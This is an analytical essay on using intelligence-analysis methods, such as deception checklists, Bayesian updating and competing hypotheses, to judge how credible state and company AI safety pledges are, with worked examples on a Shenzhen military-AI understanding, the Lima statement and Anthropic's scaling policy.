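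A simple way to counter national bias is to swap the countries. If a Chinese laboratory released a model before finishing its tests, an American analyst might see proof that Beijing doesn't care about safety. The analyst should then ask what they would have concluded about a laboratory in California, where they might have blamed a short-staffed team and a deadline. Chinese analysts can do the same in reverse.

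### Checking for deception

*Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021) reproduces four checklists by Heuer and Randolph Pherson for detecting deception. Heuer and Pherson recommend using them when, for example, the speaker has deceived before, when the conclusion rests on one crucial report, or when accepting the report would mean spending a lot or giving up an important assumption. The checklists therefore clearly apply to a safety pledge on which a government might base its export policy.

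Suppose a ministry invites foreign journalists to a laboratory and hands them a glowing report on its newest model. The checklists apply as follows:

- **Motive, opportunity and means.** What would the ministry gain if foreigners believed the report? Does it control what they see? What would exposure cost it, and would it have to give away real secrets to be convincing? Can it find out whether the story has worked, for example by reading the coverage?
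- **Past practice.** Has this government staged such visits before? If it hasn't, has anything changed that would give it a reason to start?
- **Control of sources.** Could the ministry lean on the people who supplied the information? Did they see the tests themselves, or did somebody tell them about the results? Have they been right before?
- **Evaluation of evidence.** Do other kinds of source agree? Has somebody checked the translation? Is anything missing that ought to be there, such as the names of the testers or the results that went badly?

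For open-source work, control of sources is usually the most important of the four. Ten news stories that quote one official count as one source. A state broadcaster that repeats its foreign ministry adds no independent evidence, and neither does an American newspaper that repeats an unnamed American official. Heuer and Pherson advise looking for material details that can be confirmed, such as a document or an address. In this case, the journalists could ask for the model's identifying code and later compare it with the version on sale.

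The checklists can also mislead the people who use them. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* quotes a warning that good deception leaves no evidence, while analysts who expect deception often find evidence of it that isn't there. Heuer and Pherson therefore add the checklist answers as rows in the ACH matrix, so that analysts weigh deception against the other explanations. Almost every government has a motive to look responsible, so the motive alone doesn't help distinguish honest governments from dishonest ones.

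### Putting numbers on it

Assigning probabilities makes the analyst state how much each piece of evidence matters. *Midway Revisited* (Stech and Elsässer, 2004) proposed a prototype for detecting military deception that combines competing hypotheses with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities that a computer updates as evidence comes in. An analyst of AI pledges can do the same calculation by hand. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measured.

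Suppose an analyst is judging whether a state tests its frontier models for loss of control before using them, and starts with a probability of 0.40. Of 100 states like this one, 40 would run the tests and 60 would not. Then the state signs a summit declaration. Signing is easy, so perhaps 90% of the states that test would sign, as would 80% of those that don't. That makes 36 signatories that test and 48 that don't, so the estimate rises from 0.40 to 36/84, or about 0.43.

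Next the analyst learns that the state has a staffed body that publishes test results on the country's own flagship models. Suppose half the states that test have such a body, but only a tenth of the others do. Among the 84 signatories, 18 that test and about 5 that don't would then have one, so the estimated probability that this state tests rises to 0.79.

| What the analyst knows | How often states that test show this | How often other states do | Estimate |
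|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | – | – | 0.40 |
| The state signed a declaration | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.43 |
| It also has a staffed body that publishes results | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.79 |
| The same, if insincere states often stage such bodies | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.56 |
| It signed, but no such body exists | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.29 |

If insincere states would set up the body just for show 30% of the time, the estimate reaches only 0.56. Another speech would barely change that estimate. The most useful next step is therefore to find out how hard the body would be to fake, for example by checking whether outsiders have reproduced any of its results.

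If the analyst establishes that no such body exists, the estimate drops to 0.29, lower than before the state signed anything. But failing to find a body is weaker evidence, because a foreign analyst could easily miss one that publishes nothing in English, or nothing at all.

As with the Paris statement, the analyst would learn more from a refusal to sign than from a signature. On the same figures, 4 of the states that test and 12 of the others would refuse, so a refusal would lower the estimate from 0.40 to 0.25.

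Analysts can easily make two mistakes with this method. The first is counting the same evidence repeatedly. A state that signs one declaration will probably sign the next, so analysts who treated ten signatures as ten separate pieces of evidence would raise their estimate from 0.40 to 0.68 without learning anything new. The second is forgetting how much the result depends on the starting figure. After seeing both the signature and the body, an analyst who started at 0.10 would end at 0.38, and one who started at 0.70 would end at 0.93. Two analysts can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about the country, but if they write down their starting figures, they can at least see why.

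### Believing too much and dismissing everything

Heuer cites Barton Whaley's study of 68 cases of strategic surprise or deception between 1914 and 1968. Deception succeeded in 91% of the cases where it was tried, and 79% of the cases exploited something the victim already believed. There were warnings in every case. The success rate may be inflated, since historians find surprise attacks more interesting than failed tricks, but the pattern is still a good reason to be wary of a safety statement that says what its readers hoped to hear. A Western official who badly wants a treaty is easily persuaded by a promising speech from Beijing, and a Chinese official who is sure that American safety rules are a plot will just as readily believe a weak story that confirms it.

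Whaley also found ten cases in which an enemy's detailed military plans leaked before an attack. The recipients believed all five of the fake plans and rejected four of the five genuine ones as fakes. Ten cases are too few to say how common such mistakes are, but they show that analysts can err by doubting true information as well as by believing false information. In November 1977, when Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, announced that he would visit Jerusalem, Israeli military intelligence judged that he was most likely covering preparations for an attack. Sadat made the visit, and the two countries signed a peace treaty in 1979.

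Heuer thinks deception is an attractive explanation because it is orderly. It explains accidents, muddle and quarrels between ministries as parts of one clever plan, and it makes the analyst who spots it look shrewd. Once an analyst has assumed deception, it is almost impossible to disprove. More vigilance doesn't necessarily help, because an analyst who distrusts all the evidence falls back on preconceptions and tends to reject whatever doesn't fit them.

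Which mistake is worse depends on the decision. Suppose a government is thinking of relaxing its own precautions because of a rival's pledge. Relaxing them does 10 units of harm if the pledge is false, and refusing to relax them does 4 if it is true, through wasted effort and by giving the rival less reason to hold back. Relaxing is then worthwhile only if the pledge is more than 71% likely to be true (10 divided by 14), so an estimate of 0.79 would justify it but 0.56 would not.

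Now suppose the government is deciding whether to join the rival in a hotline for AI accidents. It loses 1 by joining if the rival is insincere, and 9 by refusing if the rival is sincere, because a warning might never arrive. Joining is worthwhile at any probability of sincerity above 0.10, so even the pessimistic estimate of 0.29 is enough. An analyst can therefore advise on the hotline without first deciding whether the rival is honest, and it is a mistake to delay every decision until that is settled.

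Both mistakes also affect what governments do next. If outsiders praise a press release as warmly as a published test result, or sneer at both, no government has a reason to pay for the tests. An analyst who dismisses everything gives up the only influence outsiders have over closed programmes, which is to respond more favourably to better evidence. Dismissal can still look safe for the analyst's reputation, since few people remember a sceptic who was wrong about a quiet success.

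The most common form of excessive suspicion is to treat secrecy as guilt. Careful laboratories keep secrets too. Suppose 80% of the states that test their models would publish nothing about the results, and 90% of the states that don't test would publish nothing either. Silence then lowers the estimated probability that a state tests its models only from 0.40 to 0.37.

Some kinds of secrecy are more informative to an outsider. If a laboratory published results for every small model but stopped when its flagship arrived, the analyst should ask why. A state's refusal to take a test that protected its secrets would also be informative. If 20% of careful states and 70% of careless ones would refuse, a refusal would lower the estimated probability that the state is careful from 0.40 to 0.16. No such test is ready for use between rival governments, so nobody can yet draw that conclusion about a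 real state.

### Two real statements

The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen is hard to score because its exact claim is unclear. Scott Bessent worded it in two ways, and Lawder and Chiacu quote a third, narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Under that version, a general could order an offensive and leave every later decision to machines.

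The Lima statement on nuclear weapons and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's frontier safety framework, are useful for comparison:

| Criterion | Shenzhen understanding, 2026 | Lima statement, 2024 | Anthropic's framework, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Checkability | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ease of withdrawal | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Language versions | 0 | 2 | Does not apply |
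| Money and staff | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Shenzhen gets its zeros because there is no written text, matching Chinese account or published monitoring plan. Bessent also said that the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition in AI, so neither side seems to have given up anything it wanted.

At least three explanations are plausible. The leaders may have agreed on a definite limit for military AI, they may have spoken generally about human control and left Bessent to make it more specific, or one side may have wanted to look restrained while building autonomous weapons. If they had agreed on a definite limit, we would expect matching sentences in both governments' accounts, as there were after Lima. There are none this time, which is evidence against a definite limit but not decisive, since the two sides may be saving the text for a later meeting. No published evidence favours the third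 explanation, and both sides' secrecy fits all three.

The control-of-sources check applies here too, because VOA, TechRadar and Rediff all rely on Bessent's interview for the military claim, so their agreement does not confirm it. An analyst can reasonably conclude that the two leaders talked about human control, but the interview should barely change estimates of how either army uses AI.

A joint text defining a "major military operation" would raise the estimate, as would an order to commanders in either country that refers to the understanding. The estimate should fall if Trump and Xi meet in Miami in December and neither government mentions the understanding afterwards.

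The Lima statement also scores poorly, but it is the most believable of the three because of what the analyst already knew about both governments' interests, which the score leaves out.

Anthropic's framework says that the company tests its models for severe risks and that it will stop if the risks are too high. An analyst should judge these two claims separately. The testing claim is fairly strong. The company publishes results, and it opened its models to the British tests that ended in an embarrassing incident report, which a company would not stage.

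The claim about stopping is much weaker now that a pause reportedly depends on Anthropic having a significant lead. The company decides what counts as significant, so outsiders could hardly tell whether it had broken its word.

Anthropic's conduct under pressure is mixed evidence. It withdrew the promise to pause as its models became more valuable, yet it also lost a Pentagon contract rather than drop its limits on use. The contract shows that the company will give up business to keep some of its rules, but that rule was about customers, not dangerous capabilities. Two explanations for the original promise remain plausible, and both fit the open rewriting. The company may have meant the promise in 2023 and changed its mind when keeping it meant giving up more, or it may always have assumed it would never have to pause.

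If Anthropic delayed a profitable model because of a test result while a rival was ahead, an analyst should become much more confident that it would stop. If a threshold disappeared from the framework shortly after a model crossed it, as happened at xAI, both that confidence and the estimate for testing should fall. The analyst should write such conditions down, with a date, before either event happens. Heuer argues that analysts who have named in advance what would change their minds find it harder to explain that evidence away afterwards.
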